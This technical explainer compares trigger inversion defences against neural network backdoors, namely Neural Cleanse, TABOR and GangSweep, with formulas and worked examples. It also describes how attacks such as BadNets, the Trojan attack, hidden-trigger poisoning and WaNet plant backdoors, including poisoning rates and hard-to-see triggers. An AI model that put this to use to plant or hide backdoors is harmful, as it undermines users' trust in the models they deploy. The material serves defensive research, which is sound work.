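# Trigger inversion defences against neural network backdoors: Neural Cleanse, GangSweep, MESA and their successors compared

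## What is a neural network backdoor, and what does trigger inversion recover?

A neural network backdoor is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Trigger inversion defences start from the trained network and search for an input change that acts as its trigger. If they find a small patch that makes the network assign nearly every image to one class, somebody has probably tampered with it, and the defender can use the patch to retrain the network.

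Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to plant a backdoor by tampering with training data. Two years later, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced trigger inversion as a way to detect backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), is the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. It calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though a computationally heavy one.

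### A white square on a traffic sign

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels over a large set of example images. The developer then checks the accuracy on images held back from training.

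Wang and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on 32×32-pixel colour images of 43 types of German traffic sign, and planted a backdoor in it by data poisoning. They picked one sign type at random as the target label, the class to which the backdoor should send its inputs. On some of the training images, they painted a 4×4-pixel white square in the bottom right corner and changed the label to the target. The poisoned share ranged from 10% to 20% across their experiments. They then trained the network in the usual way. Because images with a white square in that corner reliably carry the target label in the poisoned data, training builds this rule into the weights along with the rules about the shapes and colours of signs.

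The backdoored model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained on unpoisoned data. Its attack success rate was 97.40%. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) defines this rate as the share of inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the trigger. The definition excludes images of the target sign because they would receive that label anyway.

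A user who receives only the backdoored model has no clean version to compare it with, and a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points is too small to raise suspicion. Gu and colleagues pointed out that held-out validation images do not reveal the backdoor either, because none of them contains the trigger.

Most of the literature writes a trigger as a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask says which pixels the trigger changes and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pattern says to what colours. Applied to an image $x$, they give

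$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the white square, $m$ is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else, and $\Delta$ is white. A mask value between 0 and 1 produces a translucent trigger.

### The attacks that the evaluations use

Researchers call the attack in this example BadNets, after the paper that introduced it. The attacker stamps a fixed patch on some training images and relabels them. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real stop sign near their office, which they photographed with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. Their backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The attack needs very little poisoned data. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) altered 0.3% of a standard training set of small photographs and reached a 100% attack success rate, with the same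 clean accuracy as an unpoisoned model.

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes the Trojan attack, which needs no access to the original training data. The attacker downloads a trained model, chooses a shape for the trigger, and computes the colours inside that shape that most strongly activate a few chosen internal neurons. The attacker then retrains the model on synthetic images to link those neurons to the target label. In the demonstration, a face-recognition network identified photographs of several people as one actor when the photographs were stamped with the trigger.

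Hidden-trigger poisoning keeps the trigger out of the training set. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) start with correctly labelled pictures of the target class and slightly alter the pixels until the network's internal activations resemble those for a picture of another class with the trigger on it. The attacker shows the patch only after deployment and can place it anywhere in the image. A patch covering less than 2% of the picture cut a two-class model's accuracy from 98% to 40%.

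In the blended attack, the attacker mixes a faint pattern into training images instead of pasting it over them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports attack success rates above 90% on face recognition after adding about 50 poisoned samples to roughly 600,000 clean ones. The paper also describes using a pair of reading glasses as a physical trigger.

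Some triggers do not fit the mask-and-pattern formula well. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the whole image along one fixed, smooth distortion field, which shifts existing pixels slightly and adds nothing new to the picture. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with less than 8% for four earlier types of trigger.

Nguyen and Tran had already replaced the fixed pattern with input-specific triggers in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). They train a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and they train the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, matched triggers succeeded 99.32% of the time, while the classifier still correctly labelled 88.16% of images that carried a trigger made for another image.

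Backdoors also differ in which inputs they affect. The traffic-sign backdoor is universal, meaning it works on images of all the other signs. A source-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes, and the trigger has no effect on the rest. Both kinds have a single target label. In an all-to-all attack, the same trigger makes the model label each class as the next one on the list, so every label is a target.

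### What the defender has to work with

Trigger inversion suits someone who receives a model that others trained. Reese and colleagues say their programme concentrated on this situation because organisations take models from vendors and public repositories, or build on existing ones, and often cannot inspect the training data. The defender has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore calculate how changing any pixel would change each output. The defender also has some clean, correctly labelled images and a computer with a graphics processor, but does not have the training set or any triggered images, and does not know the trigger or its target label.

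These limits exclude defences that look for suspicious items in the training data. They also make simple checks unreliable. For example, Wang and colleagues consistently failed to expose one of their backdoored traffic-sign models by checking whether its everyday mistakes leaned towards the target label.

### The search and the verdict

For a suspected target label $t$, the task is to find a change $T$ that makes the model $f$ return $t$ for nearly all clean images of other classes. A general way to write it is

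$$\min_{T}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(T(x_i)),\,t\big) + \lambda R(T).$$

The first term averages the loss $\ell$ over $n$ clean images and falls as $T$ moves more of them to label $t$. The second, $R(T)$, penalises changes that an attacker would be unlikely to use, such as very large ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When $T$ consists of a mask and a pattern with continuous values, gradient descent can solve the problem by starting from a random patch and repeatedly adjusting every value in the direction that lowers the total.

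The problem is only useful as a test if $T$ is restricted, because any accurate classifier, backdoored or not, returns label $t$ when a good picture of $t$ covers the entire image. A high attack success rate therefore proves little by itself, but it is much harder to explain without a backdoor when the trigger is a tiny patch.

A similar search produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network with no backdoor misclassifies them. The alteration is usually computed for one image and generally fails on others, whereas a standard backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images without being recomputed. An attacker has to build a backdoor into the network's weights, while Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models.

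The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some backdoors use input-specific triggers, which change with every image but still work because an attacker trained the model to respond to them. Universal adversarial perturbations fool a clean network on many different images, though they tend to be more conspicuous than planted triggers. Qiao and colleagues note that adversarial patches often have to be large and vividly coloured, while a backdoor can respond to a single pixel. But some clean models also respond to small universal patterns, called natural triggers, and a defender who finds one may mistake it for an attacker's work.

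An inversion detector works in two steps. It first generates a candidate trigger for every label, since the defender does not know which one the attacker chose, which means 43 searches for the traffic-sign model. It then checks whether any candidate indicates a backdoor and, if so, marks that candidate's label as infected. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its candidate is much smaller than those for the other labels.

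The search for a trigger and the rule that decides whether a model is backdoored can fail independently. A search restricted to patches may be unable to represent a trigger that warps the image, in which case no decision rule can detect the backdoor. A search may also recover a large trigger fairly well, but a decision rule based on size may still miss it. When a detector misses a backdoor, knowing which part failed is useful because a better trigger generator won't fix a bad decision rule.

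### The test images

The number of labels determines how many searches a detector must run and how many candidates it can compare. This number varies widely across the datasets in the main evaluations.

| Dataset | Content | Labels | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 28×28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants and objects | 100 | 32×32 |
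| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32×32 |
| CelebA | Faces, sorted by three attributes | 8 | 64×64 |
| PubFig | Faces of public figures | 65 | 224×224 |
| YouTube Face | Faces from videos | 1,283 | 55×47 |
| VGG-Face | Faces | 2,622 | 224×224 |
| ImageNet, small subset | Photographs | 10 | 224×224 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers usually use only some of its classes. *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) used the ten-class subset in the table, while *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a later detector on 200 classes. CIFAR-10 appears in more of these evaluations than the large face sets do. It takes little compute to work with, but comparing only ten candidates gives weak evidence that one of them is abnormal.

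### Three ways to generate candidates

Neural Cleanse optimises one mask and one pattern for each label, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. For each label, GangSweep trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs a change meant to make the classifier assign that label to the image. MESA, by Qiao and colleagues, trains generators that turn random noise into many different triggers, and it rewards variety (high entropy) among those that work.

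All three methods return triggers that may differ from the attacker's. On the traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse placed its patch in the correct corner, but its mask values added up to 14.71 instead of 16, and many of its pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that training may not teach the network the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor does not need.

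Qiao and colleagues found that the mismatch can be much wider. They planted a single 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 model, repeated the search from different random starting points, and obtained a continuous range of patterns, many with a higher attack success rate than the original. They called this range the valid trigger distribution, which covers all the patterns that activate a given backdoor, weighted by how well they do so. The attacker's trigger is one point in this distribution, and a search that returns a single candidate may stop far from it. Such a candidate can still reveal that the backdoor exists, but retraining the network to ignore that candidate may leave the attacker's trigger working.

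## How does Neural Cleanse find a trigger by keeping it small?

Neural Cleanse relies on a geometric view of how poisoning changes a classifier. A trained classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving a picture of a stop sign into another sign's region usually takes a large change to the pixels, and a larger one still if the same change has to work on every picture of every other sign. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so that adding the trigger to an image from any region moves it into the target label's region. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed will choose a small trigger.

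Wang and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let $|T_t|$ be the size of the trigger for target label $t$, and let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the smallest single change that sends images of all other classes to label $i$. In a backdoored model,

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left half follows from the definitions, because the trigger is itself a change that sends every image to $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half is an assumption about attackers and clean labels. It fails if the attacker uses a large trigger or if a small change is enough to send every image to some clean label.

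A defender does not know $|T_t|$, but can estimate $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for each label $i$ by searching for a small change that makes the model assign inputs to that label, then compare the estimates across labels.

### One search for each label

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger as a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask has one value per pixel, shared by the three colour channels, and the pattern has three. On a 32×32 colour image, the search therefore adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used only mask values of 0 and 1. Neural Cleanse lets the mask vary continuously between the two because gradient descent works by small adjustments.

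For a suspected label $t$ and clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the objective is

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to $t$. It is about 0.69 when that probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term uses the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values because none of them is negative. The mask for an opaque 4×4 patch has an L1 norm of 16.

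The L1 norm makes the search drop pixels that it does not need. Raising any mask value by a small amount adds $\lambda$ times that amount to the total loss, whatever the current value. A pixel therefore stays in the mask only if it lowers the cross-entropy by at least as much as it raises the penalty, and the mask values of the other pixels fall to zero. However, a few opaque pixels can have the same L1 norm as many faint ones. For example, 16 pixels with a mask value of 1 and 160 pixels with a value of 0.1 both add up to 16.

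No single value of $\lambda$ suits every label and model. If it is too small, the search can cover most of the image with features of the target class, and if it is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label $t$. They say that the exact success threshold made little difference to detection. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to analyse backdoors from captured examples, describes $\lambda$ as starting low so that the search first finds a pattern that works, and then rising gradually to shrink it.

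The method forces every candidate trigger to succeed, so success rates barely help identify the infected label, and it has to rely on the size of the mask instead. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) measured the success rates on models that match images with text. The recovered triggers succeeded on more than 99% of images for both the backdoored classes and the others, with average differences of less than one percentage point.

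Wang and colleagues run each search with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Their main experiments used the training images, which a defender would not normally have. They repeated the detection tests with half of the held-out test images and again separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones.

### The outlier test, with numbers

The searches give the defender one mask size per label. To decide whether a mask is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse compares it with the masks for the same model's other labels. A fixed limit would not work, because a mask of size 170 would be very large on a handwritten digit but modest on a large photograph of a face.

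Suppose a ten-label model gives these mask sizes:

$$12,\ 48,\ 50,\ 52,\ 55,\ 57,\ 60,\ 62,\ 65,\ 70.$$

The median is halfway between 55 and 57, at 56. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 44, 8, 6, 4, 1, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 14. Their own median is 6, and this is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a label with mask size $s_i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{|s_i-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

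so the smallest mask scores $44/(1.4826\times 6)\approx 4.9$. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In this example, any mask below about 38 would count as infected. The next smallest, at 48, scores 0.9. An unusually large mask never counts as evidence of a backdoor, whatever its index. When papers give a single anomaly index for a whole model, they mean the index of its smallest mask, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out.

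The test uses medians because one extreme value barely moves the median or the MAD, but can distort the mean and standard deviation enough to go undetected. The ten sizes have a mean of 53.1 and a standard deviation of about 16. The infected label's size of 12 inflates that standard deviation, so the label would be only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean.

For values that follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by the constant 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so an index of 2 corresponds to two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues say that a label above this threshold has a greater than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure describes how rarely a normal distribution would produce such a value, not the probability that someone planted a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mask sizes do not follow a normal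 distribution exactly, because they cannot be negative and their distribution is lopsided. The threshold applies to each label separately, so a model with more labels has more chances of a false alarm.

The result also depends heavily on how much mask size varies across the clean labels. With the same median of 56 but a MAD of 20, the mask of 12 would score only 1.5, and the detector would miss it.

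A threshold of 2 is a convention, and other detectors use other values. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a similar test with a threshold of 7. The test searches separately for each pair of source and target classes, and for patch triggers it scores the reciprocal of the number of pixels in the mask. Taking reciprocals stretches the differences between small masks. If the ten sizes above were pixel counts, the reciprocal of 12 would lie about 34 MADs from the median, so a threshold of 7 on reciprocals is not necessarily stricter than a threshold of 2 on sizes. In the paper's experiments, the test detected all the backdoored class pairs except those from an all-to-all BadNets attack and from the warping attack, WaNet.

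### Six backdoored models and their clean counterparts

In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They made four of them with BadNets, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image (4×4 pixels on MNIST and GTSRB, 5×5 on YouTube Face and 24×24 on PubFig). The other two were face-recognition models that Liu and colleagues had backdoored with the Trojan attack. One responded to a coloured square and the other to a watermark of text and a symbol, each covering about 7% of the image.

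All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. In every backdoored model, the infected label's mask was smaller than every clean label's mask, although in two of the six the detector also flagged some clean labels. When the white square in the four BadNets tasks was replaced with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the method detected all four backdoors. It also detected backdoors that used triangles and checkerboards as triggers on traffic signs.

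Six pairs of models are enough to show that the idea works, but too few to estimate an error rate. Cheng and colleagues later ran Neural Cleanse on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models from a US government competition. The triggers were small, single-colour polygons that worked on every class, which was close to the attack Wang and colleagues had designed the method to detect. Even so, Neural Cleanse classified only 88% of the models correctly.

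### How closely the recovered triggers match the originals

Wang and colleagues report attack success rates above 97.5% for all the recovered triggers, compared with above 97.0% for the attackers' originals. They then compared both sets of triggers by size, position and effect on the network's internal activations.

| Model | Attack | Original mask size | Recovered mask size | Activation relative to original | Overlap of key neurons |
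|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | 89% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | 89% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | 86% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 | 74% | 0.78 |
| VGG-Face, square | Trojan | 3,481 | 311.2 | 47% | 0.10 |
| VGG-Face, watermark | Trojan | 3,598 | 574.2 | 50% | 0.12 |

For the BadNets models, the search put its patch in the correct corner every time. Three of the four masks were only slightly smaller than the original trigger. The PubFig mask was less than a third of the original size, so part of the 24×24 square was evidently enough for the network to recognise the trigger.

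The match was much worse for the Trojan attack. The recovered triggers looked different from the originals and appeared in different parts of the image. The recovered mask was about one eleventh the size of the original for the square trigger and about one sixth for the watermark.

The last two columns of the table compare activations in the second-to-last layer, where the network represents an image just before choosing a label. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in that layer by how much more strongly they responded to triggered images than to clean ones, and took the top 1%. The attack still worked when they set all the other neurons to zero, so these few were enough for the backdoor to work. They then measured the average activation of these neurons on 1,000 images. In all six models, the recovered triggers raised it to three to seven times its level on clean images. This was at least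 74% of the activation that the original trigger produced in the BadNets models, and about half in the two Trojan models.

The overlap column compares the triggers more strictly. Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons for the original trigger and for the recovered trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two lists were identical. The ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan models. So for the Trojan attack, Neural Cleanse found an input change that leads to the target label mostly through different neurons from the original trigger.

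Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Trojan attack's retraining step, which unavoidably affects neurons other than the few the attacker chose. The model then responds to a wider range of triggers, and a search that rewards small masks returns the smallest trigger it can find. More recent work suggests that this difference is a matter of degree. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that poisoned training, including with BadNets, generally maps many different pixel patterns to the same region of a network's feature space.

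The mismatch can make the backdoor harder to remove, but it may help detection, because a recovered mask of 311 is easier to distinguish from the clean labels' masks than a mask of 3,481 would be.

### TABOR's additional penalties

According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), most later inversion methods kept Neural Cleanse's division of the trigger into a mask and a pattern. One of the earliest was TABOR (2019). Guo, Wang and colleagues argue in *TABOR* that size alone is too weak a guide to which candidates are real. The search returns a candidate for every label of every model, so a detector has to separate planted triggers from many accidental ones.

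To see what accidental triggers looked like, Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign model and examined the candidate triggers an inversion search returned. Some were very large or consisted of scattered pixels. Others were compact but lay across the middle of the sign and hid it. A third kind covered the planted trigger but extended well beyond it. Their method, TABOR, adds a penalty for each of these faults to the cross-entropy loss.

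| Fault | Penalty | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Too large | $\lambda_1E(m)+\lambda_2E(\Delta')$ | Total size of the mask, and of the colour outside it |
| Scattered | $\lambda_3s(m)+\lambda_4s(\Delta')$ | Differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Hides the object | $\lambda_5\,\ell(f((1-m)\odot x),\,y)$ | Whether the model still finds the true label $y$ once the trigger area is blanked out |
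| Extends beyond the planted trigger | $\lambda_6\,\ell(f(m\odot\Delta),\,t)$ | Whether the trigger alone, on an empty background, produces the target label |

Here $\Delta'=(1-m)\odot\Delta$ is the part of the pattern that lies outside the mask, and $E$ is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms. The function $s$ adds up the squared differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. A solid 4×4 square away from the edge of the image has an $s$ of 16, because 16 pairs of neighbouring pixels straddle its border. Sixteen isolated pixels have an $s$ of 64, although Neural Cleanse would treat the two masks as equally large.

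The third penalty relies on the assumption that the attacker puts the trigger in a corner. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols placed there, arguing that a trigger in the middle of a sign would interfere with how people read it. The penalty rises when a candidate trigger lies across the sign, because blanking it out removes the evidence for the true label. The model still recognises the sign when the blanked-out candidate is in a corner.

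The fourth penalty borrows from methods that explain a network's decision by finding the smallest part of the input that would produce it. A planted trigger should be enough by itself to produce the target label. This penalty does not depend on the number of pixels, so it can shrink a candidate trigger only when combined with the penalties on size.

TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a combined score. A candidate scores better if it is small and compact, if it works on many images, if the model classifies those images correctly once the candidate is cut out, and if the important pixels alone still produce the target label. TABOR then applies the same MAD calculation to this score.

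In the 2019 experiments, Guo and colleagues planted 20 triggers in traffic-sign models and measured how well each recovered mask overlapped the true one. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the recovered mask misses part of the trigger or covers area outside it. TABOR scored higher than Neural Cleanse on 18 of the 20. For an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner, TABOR scored 0.97 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.58.

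A shorter version appeared at a conference in 2020 as *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. It drops the penalties for scattered masks and hidden objects, and turns the fourth penalty into a separate pruning step after the search. This step looks for the smallest part of the triggered images that still produces the target label and discards the rest of the candidate. The new outlier score combines the candidate's success rate with the amount of mask that pruning removes, since accidental triggers tend to lose more.

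Guo and colleagues tested this version on 100 models with BadNets backdoors, 20 for each of five datasets. Neural Cleanse identified the infected label in 54 of them, and TABOR in all 100. To separate the effect of the search from that of the decision rule, they also applied TABOR's outlier score to the candidates from Neural Cleanse's search. This combination identified the infected label in 82 models, so the better decision rule accounts for 28 of the 46 additional detections and the better search for the other 18. In those 28 models, Neural Cleanse had found a usable candidate for the infected label, but its own decision rule did not flag it. However, TABOR flagged at least one clean label alongside the infected one in 11 models, while the combination did so in only one.

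Neural Cleanse did far worse in these tests than in the original ones. It found the infected label in only 5 of the 20 traffic-sign models. It also wrongly flagged the clean traffic-sign model that Guo and colleagues had trained, though it had passed the one that Wang and colleagues trained. The greater variety of triggers may not explain the whole gap, because Wang and colleagues had reported detecting white squares from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels, the same range of sizes as the traffic-sign triggers in the 2019 version of the study. Differences in how the two groups trained their models and configured the search probably explain some of the gap, so it is less certain how far Neural Cleanse trailed than that it ranked lower.

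The main objection to TABOR is that it has six weights to set, while Neural Cleanse has one. Guo and colleagues chose the starting values by hand and used different ones for traffic signs and larger photographs. The starting weight on mask size, $\lambda_1$, is a thousand times larger for the photographs. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which starting values would recover it best.

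Guo and colleagues reply that the starting values matter little, because TABOR adjusts the weights as it runs. It multiplies all six by a fixed factor when the candidate trigger succeeds often enough and divides them by the same factor when it does not. They tried every combination of two values for each weight and found almost no effect on detection. But they ran this check on a single traffic-sign model with a single 8×8 trigger, so it is weak evidence about other datasets. They also did not test how much each penalty contributes, leaving that for future work. The 2020 version dropped two of the penalties and still had strong results, which suggests that those two were not essential.

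Inversion methods differ mostly in the penalties they add. Cheng and colleagues argue, with TABOR among their examples, that designers usually need to know what kind of attack to expect in order to choose those penalties and their weights. TABOR favours compact shapes in corners, which helps if the attacker used one but could steer the search away from a trigger spread across the image. Guo and colleagues accept that an attacker could deliberately break TABOR's assumptions. In that case, they would return to the plain Neural Cleanse search and keep only TABOR's new outlier score.

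Developers have nevertheless continued to add such penalties. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, which penalises a mask for each separate piece it contains. This measures scatter more directly than TABOR's comparison of neighbouring pixels. TopoTrigger also runs the search several times and rewards each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones, so the result depends less on where a single search stops.

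## How does GangSweep train a generator to produce triggers?

Neural Cleanse and TABOR adjust the pixels of a candidate trigger directly, while GangSweep trains a generator to produce candidates. Zhu and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

An ordinary GAN consists of two networks with opposing objectives. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives both real and generated images, and outputs the probability that each one is real. The standard objective is

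$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator to raise this value, so that it gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The next step adjusts the generator to lower the value, so that it produces images the discriminator rates as real. If training succeeds, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones. The generator never receives real images, so all its information about them comes through the discriminator.

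### One generator for each label

For each suspected label $t$, GangSweep trains a generator on the defender's clean images. The generator is a ResNet-style network, a design previously used to change the style of images. It takes a clean image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size, which GangSweep adds to the image. The suspect model $f$ then classifies $x+G(x)$. Training adjusts the generator's weights while the suspect model's weights stay fixed.

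Unlike Neural Cleanse's single patch, these perturbations can differ from image to image, and nothing in the training requires them to match.

The training loss has two terms. One measures how far the target label is from being the model's answer:

$$L_{adv}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f(x+G(x))_i-f(x+G(x))_t,\;k\Big).$$

If the model gives the target label a probability of 20% and the most probable other label 70%, $L_{adv}$ is 0.5. Zhu and colleagues describe $k$ as encouraging confident classification, but they set it to 0, so the loss is zero as soon as the target label has the highest probability, however small the margin.

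The other term, $L_{pert}$, is the average L2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The total loss is

$$L=L_{pert}+\alpha L_{adv}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 2 to encourage misclassification. After that, it is 1/2 whenever $L_{pert}$ is larger than $L_{adv}$, so that training concentrates on shrinking the perturbation, and 2 whenever $L_{pert}$ is smaller.

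Taken literally, these formulas would penalise the generator for drawing an ordinary trigger. $L_{adv}$ is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and a successful trigger can lower the total loss by at most 2. But an opaque 4×4 white square on the black background of a handwritten digit has an L2 norm of 4, so leaving the image unchanged would give a lower loss than drawing the whole square. The implementation presumably scales one of the terms, for example by averaging the squared changes over all the pixels.

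The choice of norm also affects which triggers the search favours. Neural Cleanse's L1 penalty is the same for 16 pixels changed by 1 as for 160 pixels changed by 0.1. The L2 norms of these changes are 4 and about 1.3, so GangSweep's L2 penalty favours the faint, widespread change. This suits a translucent trigger that covers the whole image, but it does less to keep triggers compact.

### A GAN without a discriminator

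Zhu and colleagues call this arrangement a GAN because the suspect model takes the discriminator's place. The term is loose, because GangSweep trains no discriminator and is closer to an attack on a fixed classifier. The suspect model sorts images into classes rather than into real and generated, and there are no real triggers to compare with the generated ones.

Researchers had already built such attacks for models without backdoors. *NAG* (2017) replaced the discriminator with the trained target classifier and trained only the generator. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) used a ResNet generator to turn each image into a perturbation, then added the perturbation to the image and passed the sum to a fixed classifier. The paper trained the generator with a "fooling loss" that rewards misclassification, and got worse results when it added a discriminator's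 loss.

Zhu and colleagues rely on GANs' ability to learn distributions when they argue that GangSweep's generator learns the unknown distribution around the target label and so exposes every trigger the attacker planted. A real GAN can learn a distribution because its discriminator is trained on samples from it. GangSweep's loss rewards any small change that makes the model return the target label, but it has no term that rewards finding all such changes.

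In one example, Zhu and colleagues planted a backdoor that responds to a patch in either bottom corner, and GangSweep recovered both patches. Its loss does not explain this result, because either patch alone would have produced the target label and drawing both increases the L2 norm by about 40%. The theory of GANs does not explain it either, but the generator's design or training may.

### Do generators find structure where other methods find noise?

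Zhu and colleagues support their argument with two sets of pictures. For the first, they trained a digit classifier to label any image with a small triangle in the bottom right corner as an 8. The generator for label 8 produced nearly the same perturbation for a 2 and a 6, and both resembled the triangle. The generator for the clean label 0 produced perturbations that differed much more between the two images.

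The second set compares GangSweep with three standard algorithms for making adversarial examples. The model was a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled images as "deer" if they contained a 3×3 white square. Given two pictures of cars, the three algorithms returned scattered pixel changes that differed between the pictures, while GangSweep's generator returned similar patterns for both, resembling the white square.

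Zhu and colleagues explain the difference using the idea of a manifold, the small part of the space of possible pixel arrays that contains realistic images. Optimising pixels directly can move an image off this manifold in any of thousands of directions. A generator first compresses the image into a few features and then builds the perturbation from them, which they argue keeps the perturbation close to the manifold. The trigger lies there too, because poisoned training images carried it.

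The comparison with adversarial examples is weak evidence for this explanation. Zhu and colleagues limited the three algorithms to perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, painting a 3×3 white square on a dark colour image is a perturbation with a norm of about 5, so the limit ruled out the planted trigger. The algorithms also computed a separate perturbation for each picture, while GangSweep trained its generator on many pictures.

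Zhu and colleagues present the three algorithms as the approach used in Neural Cleanse, but Neural Cleanse optimises one trigger over many images at once. This can produce a structured trigger even without a generator. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse was run on a CIFAR-10 model and returned a pattern resembling an airplane for the "airplane" class, which was not the target of a backdoor. The digit example also does not separate the effect of the generator from that of training on many images.

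Structure in a perturbation is not evidence of a backdoor. Poursaeed and colleagues trained their generators against ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found a bird-like shape in one universal perturbation. When they targeted a particular label, the perturbations contained patterns resembling that class. In the digit example, the infected label stands out because its perturbation hardly changes from image to image, and GangSweep's detection procedure tests a version of this property.

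### The loss surfaces

Zhu and colleagues also plotted the loss around the solutions that Neural Cleanse and GangSweep find. Neural Cleanse's plot has a wide, flat region where the loss is close to zero. The researchers argue that Neural Cleanse's search enters this region at a random point and stops there because the gradient has vanished, so it recovers at most one of several triggers. GangSweep's plot has a clearer slope towards a minimum, especially for a model with more than one trigger.

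*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method behind these plots, which starts at a solution, picks two random directions and calculates the loss at points along them. Li and colleagues warn that simple versions of these plots cannot be used to compare two networks. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Moving every weight by the same amount can then make the loss surface look steep for either the original or the rescaled network and flat for the other, even though both do the same thing. Li and colleagues therefore scale each random direction to match the size of the network's weights, filter by filter.

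Comparing GangSweep with Neural Cleanse is even harder. GangSweep adjusts a generator's weights, while Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels, which have no filters to normalise. The two methods also minimise different losses, so the same height or slope means different things in the two plots.

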